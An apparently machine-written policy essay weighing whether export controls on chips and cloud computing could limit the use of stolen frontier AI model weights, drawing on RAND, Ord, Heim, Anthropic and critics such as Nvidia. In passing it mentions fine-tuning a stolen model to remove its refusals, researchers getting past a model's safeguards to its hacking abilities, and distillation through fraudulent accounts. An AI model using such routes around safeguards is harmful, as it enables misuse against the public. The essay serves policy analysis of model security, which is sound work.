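# Using chip and cloud export controls to limit what a thief can do with stolen AI model weights

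## What a thief gains with the weights and what is still missing

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds enormous quantities of text and other data through a network of simple arithmetic operations, and a program adjusts the weights a little after each batch to improve the network's output. The finished file contains nearly everything that training produced, so anyone with a copy, suitable software and enough chips can run the model.

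Some developers, including several Chinese firms, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the output. If someone steals the weights of such a closed model, nobody can recall them, because the thief can copy them freely. But the thief still needs chips to run the model. Chips are physical goods, few companies make good ones, and the United States already restricts who may buy them. Few writers have asked directly whether tighter restrictions on chips, and on computing power generally ("compute"), could limit what a thief does with a stolen model.

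### What the copy saves

Training is the expensive part of building a model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites estimates that training GPT-4 took thousands of chip-years of computing, at a reported cost of $78 million, and that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Those models are now old, and *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of a leading model multiplies by two to three and a half each year.

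A thief avoids that cost, along with the work of gathering data and refining the training method. RAND's researchers list only two things a thief with the weights still needs to abuse the model. One is the architecture, the plan of the network that specifies how the weights fit together. They expect this to be harder to keep secret than the weights, since an engineer can memorize it and a thief might work it out from the structure of the file. The other is compute for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output.

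RAND put the price of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). At that price, the $78 million reportedly spent to train GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. This comparison somewhat overstates what a thief could buy, because it uses figures published in 2024 for a model that OpenAI released in 2023 and assumes a customer who can rent or buy chips at the market rate. Buyers whom export controls shut out of that market pay more or find no seller, and chip controls can affect the use of a stolen model only in those two ways.

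### Three things to do with a stolen model

The simplest use of a stolen model is to run it. The weights have to fit in the fast memory attached to the chips, which rules out ordinary computers. RAND estimated GPT-4's file to be terabytes in size, while a single AI chip has tens or hundreds of gigabytes of memory. The thief therefore needs several chips with fast links between them, electricity and cooling, and software that splits the model across the chips and feeds requests through it. Free software that does this exists for open-weight models. Engineers would need to do some work to adapt it to a closed model with an unfamiliar architecture, since the developer's own code may not have come with the weights.

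One working copy can do a good deal for one user, and some harmful uses are small enough for that to suffice. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a public model's full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65, though no public model finished the attack. A campaign against thousands of networks at the same time would require serving, which means running inference for many users or AI agents at once. Serving needs more chips as traffic grows.

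Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, usually with far less compute than the original training. A thief might use it to specialize the model or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning all of the weights takes more memory than running the model, because the training program has to store corrections for the weights as well as the weights themselves. It also takes suitable data and people who have trained models before. Even without fine-tuning, a thief avoids account bans and monitoring, because these happen on the developer's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore rates stolen closed weights as posing risks similar to those of open-weight models, "but potentially without any of the mitigations".

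The third use is to build better models. A laboratory could have the stolen model write training data for its next model, set thousands of copies to work on programming and experiments, or use the stolen weights as the starting point for another large round of training. The theft saves the laboratory one round of training, but it still needs the capacity to serve the stolen model on a large scale, more compute to train the next model, and research staff able to use the results.

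### The controls on chips

Export controls are rules that require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain countries or users. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for sales to China of AI chips above set performance levels and of the advanced equipment used to make them. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but the rules also cover foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded with chips that fell just under the limits, and BIS revised the limits in October 2023. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip's processor.

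Export policy has since both tightened and loosened. According to the National Law Review, BIS imposed a licence requirement in April 2025 on the H20, a chip Nvidia was selling to China, and reversed the decision by July; in January 2026 Commerce opened case-by-case review for the stronger H200.

A government that wanted to squeeze a thief's compute could pull four levers:

- Chip sales. Commerce could lower the performance limits, refuse licences it now grants, or require licences for more countries.
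- Rented computing. A customer can use chips in another country over a network without importing anything. BIS has long taken the view that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes, a bill to give BIS power over remote access to controlled items, the Remote Access Security Act, was still pending in Congress in June 2026.
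- Chipmaking equipment and HBM. Tighter limits here would hold down the number of chips that China can make for itself.
- Enforcement. More inspections and heavier penalties would reduce the number of chips that smugglers get past the existing rules.

These controls work at very different speeds. Refusing cloud service to a renter takes away compute he is using now. Blocking chip sales or catching smugglers slows the growth of a stock of chips without reducing it, and limits on chipmaking equipment affect only later chip production.

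### Controls on the model itself

All four levers act on compute, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two AI models. On June 12 it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence. The letter covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest models, and required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have them, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown, the concern was that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards to their full hacking abilities.

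Anthropic said it could not separate foreign from American users at short notice. Late that Friday, it disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026). Two weeks later, Commerce exempted a set of "trusted partners" from the rule for Mythos 5. It then dropped the rule altogether, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that neither model needed a licence any longer (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to general use on July 1, but the National Law Review reported that month that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions.

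Mayer Brown's lawyers found the legal basis novel. The Commerce Department had not previously treated a model itself as a controlled item, or network access to one as an export. The nearest precedent was in the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which included a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of advanced closed models. The government stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025.

A control of this kind does nothing about a copy that has already been stolen, because a licence rule works through the party that would otherwise hand the item over. Anthropic could obey the June letter because the models ran on computers it controlled, and its compliance cut off American customers too. A thief running the weights on his own chips doesn't need any service that Anthropic could switch off. He may well be breaking export law by moving the file across a border, but he has already committed a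 more serious offence and is probably out of reach of American courts. This is an inference from how licences work; nothing in the reporting suggests that Commerce had theft in mind in June. The same reasoning explains the interest in controlling compute. Nvidia, the cloud companies and the makers of chip equipment are identifiable businesses with a lot to lose, and a thief who needs more chips has to get them from such a business, directly or through intermediaries.

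### Has it happened?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND counted at least one leading model, "and arguably two", that had leaked irreversibly. The two statements are compatible because RAND's cases, a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024, leaked through people the developer had given them to, without a break-in. Both models were also much closer to open release than the closed systems at issue now.

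Most of the incidents that made news in 2026 did not involve stolen weights. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, without permission, and Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through an outside vendor's systems. The report describes unauthorised use of a model on somebody else's computers and does not allege that anyone took the weights. The same month, senators wrote to the heads of nine technology companies to ask, among other things, whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and neither a state that had obtained a copy nor the company it was taken from would have much reason to disclose it.

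Much of what officials describe as stealing AI is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese companies did this by asking vast numbers of questions through interfaces and subscriptions that the American companies sell. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic complained to a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges. The Atlantic Council also notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese "intellectual-property theft" after speculation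 that Moonshot had drawn on American companies' work to train its Kimi K3.

For the purposes of chip controls, distillation and weight theft are nearly opposites. A distiller never holds the American model. The American company's chips run the expensive model for him, but he has to train his own model on its answers and can lose his supply whenever the developer spots the accounts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made roughly this point in April when he argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Someone who has stolen the weights cannot be cut off this way, but has to supply all the computing time himself. Evidence that distillation has helped Chinese firms get by with fewer chips is therefore a poor guide to how far a stolen model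 would take them.

### The question

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) warns that a leak or theft of a powerful model's weights could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond, and recommends protecting the weights beforehand. Prevention is surely the better course, but if it fails, what the government can still do depends on who has the weights. A criminal group may own a few dozen chips or none, while a large Chinese laboratory already runs its own models and has the chips, software and staff to run another.

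What a thief gains also depends on how long the stolen model stays ahead of models anyone can download. The National Law Review collects two estimates of that lead from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's model-testing body. The center judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months, and in July that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 was comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. If that gap holds, a chip shortage that delayed a thief by half a year would remove much of the theft's advantage. The gap is wider for some dangerous skills. In a joint British and American test that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of software break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models averaged 20.

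Whether chip controls would reduce harm by limiting compute therefore depends on who the thief is, what they use the model for and the period considered.

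## The case that compute still limits a thief

Storing a stolen model costs almost nothing, but running it is expensive. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes the most direct argument that this protects the victim. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, wrote it when the source of progress in AI seemed to be changing. For several years, developers had improved their models mainly through larger runs of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from text. By late 2024, the press was reporting that larger runs had brought only modest gains. OpenAI had just announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and does better on hard mathematics when it has more compute to reason with. Ord asked what would follow if most further growth in compute went into this kind of inference.

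### When running costs outgrow training costs

In Ord's hypothetical, the training compute of leading models stays at about GPT-4's level while the inference compute behind each answer grows 100-fold. Stealing the weights then saves the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-class model. That saving shrinks every year because better algorithms and chips cut the cost of training such a model about fourfold annually. At that rate, the $78 million reportedly spent on GPT-4 would fall to about $5 million after two years. The thief also has to pay the higher running costs, which Ord expects to be much higher than the avoided training cost if the thief uses the model on anything like the scale of its developer's customers.

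Ord's appendix contains the arithmetic. The compute that a model uses over its lifetime is roughly

C ≈ ND + P + dNI

where N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data, P the compute for further training after pre-training, d the number of answers the model gives and I the number of tokens it generates per answer. For a GPT-4-class model Ord takes N as 10^12, D as 10^13 and I as 1,000. On those figures, running the model overtakes pre-training after about ten billion answers. If I rises 100-fold, the crossover comes after 100 million.

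A thief avoids the first two terms and needs compute only for the last, dNI. That compute rises in proportion to I, so if I grows 100-fold, a fixed number of chips gives him a hundredth as many answers. Ord applies the same reasoning to developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model can run "millions" of copies of it. With 100 times the inference per task, the same chips could handle only 1% as many tasks at once. A thief doesn't get the training chips with the weights, so he starts with the capacity to run fewer copies.

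A thief with few chips may also get worse answers to hard problems than the developer does, even with the same weights. OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version of its model that used the most inference compute, and it showed that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

Ord offers a rule of thumb for the size of this effect:

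effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A 100-fold increase in inference is two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Each counts as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, so the increase is equivalent to about 25 times as much pre-training. A thief who lacks the compute for the extra inference is therefore in roughly the position of someone whose model had a twenty-fifth of the pre-training. The 0.7 lies within a range of 0.5 to 1 that Ord takes from earlier research, so the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 100 times. He warns against relying too heavily on such formulas, because the benefit of extra inference varies a lot from task to task.

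According to Ord, extra inference helps most on problems whose solutions can be checked objectively, such as some mathematics and programming, and on problems that take people a long time. Looking for a flaw in a particular piece of software is probably one of these problems. A user can use 1,000 times the normal amount of inference on one hard problem and nothing extra on the rest. On Ord's figures, a thousandfold increase means a million tokens for one answer, which would cost less than $5 at the inference price RAND gave in 2024. A thief with a short list of targets could easily afford the running costs.

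Export controls would matter much more to a thief who wanted the model to do ordinary work in bulk. Ord suggests that the first systems able to do a person's job might cost more to run than the person's wages. A thief who stole such a system would have little reason to use it widely until the price fell, unless he valued its speed or secrecy.

### If the extra compute goes into training

All of this depends on inference growing when a model is used. Ord says the effects are different, and more ambiguous, if laboratories spend the extra inference during training. A laboratory can let a model work on problems at length, then train a new model to produce the same answers without the long working.

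His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the network and the search had chosen together, which gave the next round of search a better starting point. After 40 days and 4.9 million games, the full program had an estimated Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The network still reached 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional.

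Ord uses the example to show how quickly a laboratory might improve its models, and he doesn't apply it to theft. But a thief who stole that final network would have had a professional-strength player that needed almost no compute to run, because DeepMind had already done the searches that taught it. A copy of the weights is more valuable when the laboratory has used more inference during training.

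Ord expected inference to grow in both places. The premise that training would level off has not held up well either, since Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models rises every year. His hypothetical therefore probably understates what a thief saves today. The claim that the thief must pay to run the model doesn't depend on training leveling off, and that claim is what matters for chip controls.

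### The same model with fewer workers

Lennart Heim, who studies compute and AI policy, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about where new compute goes. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year and argued that chip controls would still be worthwhile. He compared compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but a competitor with ten factories can make far more units at a lower cost each and have capacity left over to try new products.

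A country short of chips can still concentrate them on one important training run, since even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. The shortage limits its ability to serve the model across its economy, run many experiments or keep several laboratories at the frontier at once. Heim therefore thinks export controls have less effect on any single model than on a country's AI activity as a whole.

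Heim asks readers to think of AI systems as "virtual employees" who do the sort of work a remote colleague might do. The number an economy can employ depends on its compute. He put American compute at roughly ten times China's, which would allow ten times as many AI workers. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a more recent estimate of roughly 16 times, with Chinese models still about six months behind. That lag suggests that Heim's forecast of parity was early, although a theft could bring parity overnight.

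Heim was writing about models that Chinese companies train themselves, but his argument applies fairly easily to stolen ones, because a thief gets the model without developing it and still has the same number of chips to run it on. There are two difficulties, though. First, a laboratory that replaced its own model with a stolen one would have better AI workers on the same chips, and just as many of them if the stolen model needed no more compute to run. Second, Heim's ratio measures economic and national power, which depend on one side's total relative to the other's, while the harm from a hacking campaign depends more on the absolute number of copies. If American companies could run ten million copies of a model, a country with a sixteenth of their compute could run about 600,000, which is surely enough to attack a great many networks.

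Heim also thinks controls may hurt more as training clusters grow. He estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which would raise the electricity bill and make it harder to divide the work among the chips. Nvidia's software and networking widen the gap further. This would mainly affect a thief's attempt to train a successor to the stolen model, since inference doesn't require one enormous cluster.

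### What Anthropic wants the controls to protect

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, adds a step to Heim's argument. Laboratories need compute to serve customers, to train models, and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, which let them get more out of each chip. As models take over more of the research, the laboratory with more compute can also run more of these artificial researchers. Anthropic concludes that a lead in compute compounds into a lead in algorithms, and then into a durable lead in AI. Its policy papers deserve some caution, because it makes models that someone might want to steal and competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants the government to restrict.

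The company supports its claim of a shortage by citing executives at leading Chinese laboratories who name scarce compute as a chief constraint and blame export controls for it. An executive at one large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". These executives want to buy chips, which gives them a reason to talk this way, but they were also contradicting Chinese officials and state media, who tend to describe the controls as futile. Their statements are decent evidence that chips are scarce in China, but they reveal little about how much that scarcity would hold back someone with a stolen American model.

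Anthropic's recommendations follow from its view of compute:

- Governments should act against chip smuggling and against Chinese use of controlled chips in foreign data centres. They should close gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment and spend more on enforcement.
- Governments should penalise distillation and help American laboratories to detect it. Anthropic adds that a lower ceiling on Chinese compute would hinder distillation too, because the distiller needs a minimum amount of compute of his own.
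- The United States should promote exports of American AI, so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems.

Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028 if governments cut off both improper access to chips and distillation. In its favourable scenario, China doesn't reach the abilities of 2028 American models until 2029 or 2030. A successful theft of weights would upset that forecast, because China could have a 2028 American model that same year.

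Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. Immediately after a theft, superior compute would still help the United States with adoption and distribution, which both require serving models at scale. It would no longer guarantee a lead in intelligence, which Anthropic ranks first. The United States would regain that lead only when its labs used their extra compute to build a better model than the stolen one. Anthropic also says that a government could deploy a new capability in automated targeting or software attacks within weeks. Although the company firmly supports chip controls, its account implies that a thief could put a stolen model to serious use before a shortage of compute held him back.

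### A theft in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast published in April 2025, includes a theft of this kind. It shows how the parts of the argument could fit together, but it isn't evidence that events would go this way. *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario (Dean, 2025), uses the pseudonyms OpenBrain and DeepCent for a leading American company and a leading Chinese one. In the scenario, China begins to merge its AI companies into one national project in mid-2026 and remains about six months behind. In early 2027 it steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's most advanced model.

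The theft significantly narrows the American lead and intensifies the race. The US government finds out within a month and begins to help OpenBrain protect its later models. By December 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-5, which in the scenario can speed up AI research a thousandfold. In Dean's account, China moves ahead of the United States on one kind of security during the year and then falls behind again, partly because its AI is weaker. The stolen model brings China close to the frontier only temporarily.

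According to Dean, a lead in models that speed up AI research can compound. If that is right, a shortage of compute would hurt the thief in two ways, since he could run fewer copies of Agent-2 as researchers and would have fewer chips to test their ideas on. OpenBrain would have more of both, and soon a better model as well.

Ord's rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of how much more compute the thief would need to make up the difference. Suppose the victim's next model has ten times the pre-training compute of the stolen one and is otherwise similar. To match it by giving the stolen model more time to reason, the thief would need 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, orders of magnitude more inference compute. That is roughly 27 times as much for every task, and the thief has fewer chips than the victim. On some tasks, performance would stop improving well before that point.

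Dean describes many of his predictions as highly uncertain, and this part of the argument depends heavily on the speed of automated research. If AI speeds up research only modestly, OpenBrain takes longer to replace Agent-2, and the stolen copy stays close to the frontier for longer. The compute advantage would still matter but would take longer to restore the lead.

### A cap on scale and speed

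*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, September 2026) comes closest to testing this reasoning against export control law, though it covers published models, not stolen ones. Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights they publish. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints".

For stolen weights, the sale and rental of chips seem the natural places to apply controls. This extends Khawam's thesis, with the important difference that a thief may well keep a stolen model to himself to preserve his advantage. A government that knew who he was could then focus on the compute of a single company or state, which it couldn't do if he published the weights. Ord points out that inference spreads easily across locations, while training benefits from having its chips in one place. Officials would therefore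 find it harder to spot a thief who was only running the model than one who was training a successor.

On this view, the thief will have a working copy soon after the theft and will use it at or near full strength on a few problems, but compute will limit how much he can do at once. Chips he uses for hacking can't also do research or serve paying customers, and he can't quickly buy or rent more if the controls are working. His copy also falls behind as the victim releases better models, unless he has the compute to improve it or steals again. Tighter controls would make little difference if most of the harm came from his work on those few problems, or if he already owned more chips than his plans required.

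## The case that controls do little once the weights are gone

Sella Nevo directs a research center at RAND, and his team wrote its 2024 study of how to protect model weights. In a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he called the compute for running a stolen model "negligible" beside the cost of producing the weights. He was arguing for better protection of the weights, not against chip controls. Chatham House and Nvidia do criticize the controls, each for separate reasons, but neither was discussing theft. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that smuggling and better software undermine the controls, while Nvidia complains that they strengthen its Chinese rivals.

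### One terrible use

Nevo saw almost nothing to stop a thief from abusing a model after stealing its weights. Besides compute, the thief needs the architecture and some skill in machine learning, which Nevo called "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. He also didn't expect the model's trained refusals to get in the way. He said researchers had learned from the 2023 leak of Meta's Llama model how poorly that kind of safety training holds up.

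Rodriguez, the interviewer, asked whether a stolen model would lose its value once a better one came out. Nevo thought this was a fair point about competition between countries, though a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where they would have been. He thought it hardly mattered for a single catastrophic use, because a model that can help someone kill many people can still do so after its developer releases a better one. His chief example was biology. He thought language models in 2024 were close to giving useful advice on experiments, but he wasn't sure they would make a decisive difference. He was more confident that somebody would try to misuse them. Within a month of GPT-4's launch, someone had used it to build an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, though the agent made little progress.

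The interview came out in August 2024, shortly before OpenAI announced its first model that reasons at length, so "negligible" referred to models that gave fairly short answers. Long reasoning raises the cost, but a small group's total would still be low. If the group asked a stolen model 10,000 questions and the model used a million tokens on each, the answers would cost about $50,000 at RAND's 2024 price. A current frontier model may cost several times more per token, and the group might have to pay extra for chips, but even ten times that sum is small next to the cost of training.

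Chip controls are also poorly aimed at some of the thieves Nevo had in mind, who included terrorist organisations, rogue states and anarchist hackers. The American rules mainly target China, and rogue states already face separate, strict controls. A small group elsewhere might never encounter an export rule.

All of this assumes that a few good answers can cause the worst harm. Laboratories could test that assumption by running a model they consider dangerous with only as much compute as a small group could own, then with a very large amount, and comparing the help it gives. If the dangerous help disappeared with the smaller amount, compute would be a barrier and Nevo would be wrong. Hacking may be a partial exception to his point about newer models, because defenders can use those models to find and fix the flaws that a stolen model would exploit.

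The reply that follows from Ord's and Heim's work is that controls can't stop a thief from using the model for a single attack, but they can limit how many attacks he runs at once and how many attempts he gets if most fail.

### Leaks and better software

Chip controls could fail even if a stolen model needed a lot of compute, as long as the thief could get chips despite the rules or needed fewer of them each year. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) made an early academic version of this argument. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had just released an open-weight model called Hunyuan-Large, which it said it had trained on Nvidia's H20, a slower chip that American rules then allowed it to buy. The paper concluded that more efficient training methods had "eroded the moat" around American AI. It also noted that the H20 had more memory than the usual version of the faster H100,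 96 gigabytes against 80. The extra memory would matter a good deal to a thief, who must first fit the model into memory.

By the time Chatham House published *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* in April 2026, critics of the controls had more evidence. DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model far more cheaply than its American competitors, a success that Chatham House credits to better memory management and synthetic training data. Chatham House argues that restricting hardware made sense during the Cold War, when computing power depended almost entirely on it, but that developers can now also improve a model through better algorithms, better design and more efficient inference. Smuggling is also reportedly widespread, and Chatham House thinks the grey market is growing faster than regulators can contain it.

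Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, an article for the national-security site Lawfare, mainly criticize the June order against Anthropic's models. They call the chip controls that preceded it "a cautionary tale, not a template". They write that the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed after three years of tightening. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. In 2026, they accounted for roughly 61% of usage among the top models.

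These facts are better evidence about building models than about running them. Heim expected the shortage to limit how widely China could use its models, not how good they were. The OpenRouter figures don't measure how widely China can run its models, because anyone can host an open-weight model and much of the traffic may have run on chips outside China.

Efficiency gains also help a thief less than the general trend suggests. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Much of that fall came from getting the same performance out of smaller models, but a thief has a model whose size the developer already chose. He can compress the weights or use better software, and Jin and colleagues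 report that vLLM, a free program for serving models, handles two to four times as much traffic on the same chips. To get the rest of the saving, he would have to train a smaller model. The same trend also brings freely downloadable models closer to the stolen one in performance, which makes the theft less valuable.

The controls may themselves encourage efficiency. Jin and colleagues counted how often programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied software projects in the weeks around four American policy events, three of them export-control rules. Weekly copies of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the group they associated with China, and by 0.012 in the American group. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also increased their output on compression, efficient inference and similar subjects relative to Americans. This evidence is suggestive at most,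 because Jin and colleagues assigned activity to a country by the hour at which it happened, which can't separate China from other places with similar waking hours, and they claim only an association.

The claim that controls leak is also in tension with the claim that the best chips no longer matter much. In November 2026, The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* described research that had found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open models, suggesting that the developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If so, the controls leak, but these models are no longer evidence that Chinese laboratories can do without the best chips. The natural conclusion would be to enforce the controls better.

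Export controls on chips and cloud computing are hard to enforce, for reasons that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sets out. The controls depend on officials being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from getting equivalent computing power through the cloud. The rules alone do not give officials the means to do any of this.

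Chatham House would keep the controls. It accepts that they have limited Chinese companies' compute but says they can't work alone. It would add compute thresholds for training, checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and limits on what users can ask a model to do and at what scale. A theft would defeat the limits on requests, but the thresholds and cloud checks would still have some effect, so the scheme would depend more on controlling compute after a theft than before.

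This argument works against tighter controls only if smuggling and efficiency make up for each new restriction fairly quickly. A recent rule will help test this. On November 16, 2026, BIS announced that data centres outside the United States would need a licence to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, Tencent said that reduced access could lengthen the development of a future Hunyuan model, and its president told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Defenders of controls can fairly cite this in reply, since Tencent was the company whose efficiency had impressed the Berkeley researchers. The critics would be proved right if both companies released their models on schedule and kept expanding their services, but long delays in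 2027 would count heavily against them.

### What tightening might cost

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that controls defeat their own purpose because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which gives those suppliers the revenue and customers they need to improve. In May 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, according to OODA Loop. He said of the local companies that the controls "gave them the spirit" and that government support sped up their work. A year later he told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026).

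Huang extended the argument beyond China in remarks to Congress in December 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*, he compared AI chips to 5G telephone networks and warned that Huawei could use a protected home market to build alternative standards and then expand abroad. He also said that national security must set the limits on what companies sell.

Export controls also cost American companies sales. Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a ‘failure’* reports Huang's estimate that the Chinese AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026, and his view that letting Nvidia compete for it would bring tax revenue and American jobs. "Every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy," Nvidia's finance chief said, as quoted by Fortune (2025). Those sales would also benefit Nvidia. The Indian Express reports that it sold $2.4 billion of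 licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, before it stopped those shipments. That was only about 2% of its quarterly revenue, which Global Times' *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* puts at $115.8 billion, so the company's interest lies mainly in the sales it hopes to make.

Huang has sometimes overstated his case. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, from May 2026, he says China doesn't need Nvidia's chips because Huawei has done so well. If he were right, tighter controls would barely inconvenience a Chinese thief. But Tencent and Alibaba warned their investors about the November rule, which they would have had little reason to do if China didn't need the chips.

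Some people who don't sell chips have made similar arguments. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, said that a complete American ban could give Huawei a larger share of the market, according to IBTimes Australia's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Exit Could Hand China's AI Chip Market to Huawei*. President Trump backed Huang's position despite opposition within his government, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). Huang told Fox Business that Trump wants American companies to win everywhere because their sales bring in taxes and jobs and lead other countries to build on American technology. The Trump administration approved sales of the H200 to China on conditions that included adequate supply in the United States.

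Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, published in August 2026, argues more broadly that controls can gain time but can no longer decide who leads in AI, and that they do nothing to attract talent, start companies or strengthen alliances. It doesn't claim that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, and it grants that limits on chipmaking equipment still cause China real costs and delays. Chatham House thinks Washington's changes of course have made planning harder for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, all part of the chip supply chain. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that each time Washington cuts off access to American AI, other governments learn that depending on it is risky. These disputes use up some of the goodwill a government would need if it wanted allies' help after a theft.

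Huang's argument assumes that Beijing would push less hard for its own chips if Nvidia could sell freely in China. But after Washington approved limited exports of the H200, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the chip, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, even though it was better than the domestic chips available to them. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) notes that Nvidia itself told American regulators in August that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products. Beijing seems willing to protect Huawei's market even when Washington allows exports. Huang could answer that years of American controls led Beijing to act this way, and Jin and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that such restrictions spurred Chinese firms to replace American technology. His argument would be refuted if Huawei's orders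 and state support grew just as fast during a period when Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely.

Defenders of controls reply that chipmakers need more than customers. Huawei's suppliers also need equipment and memory that the United States restricts, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that the equipment controls were crucial to keeping the American lead, according to The Korea Times. The newspaper also reports that Anthropic's Amodei argues, contrary to Huang, that selling chips to China would boost its domestic chip industry.

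A theft would change this calculation, although neither side has discussed it in those terms. A chip industry takes years to build, while a stolen model's lead may last only months. If Washington tightened the rules after a theft, any chip shortage would affect the thief well before Huawei could turn its extra revenue into better chips, and by then the stolen model might be obsolete. This also gives some support to selling chips before a theft, since customers who depend on Nvidia have more to lose from a sudden cut-off. But Nvidia can't take back the chips it has already sold, and those chips would run a stolen model as well as any other model.

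## How many chips it takes to run a stolen model

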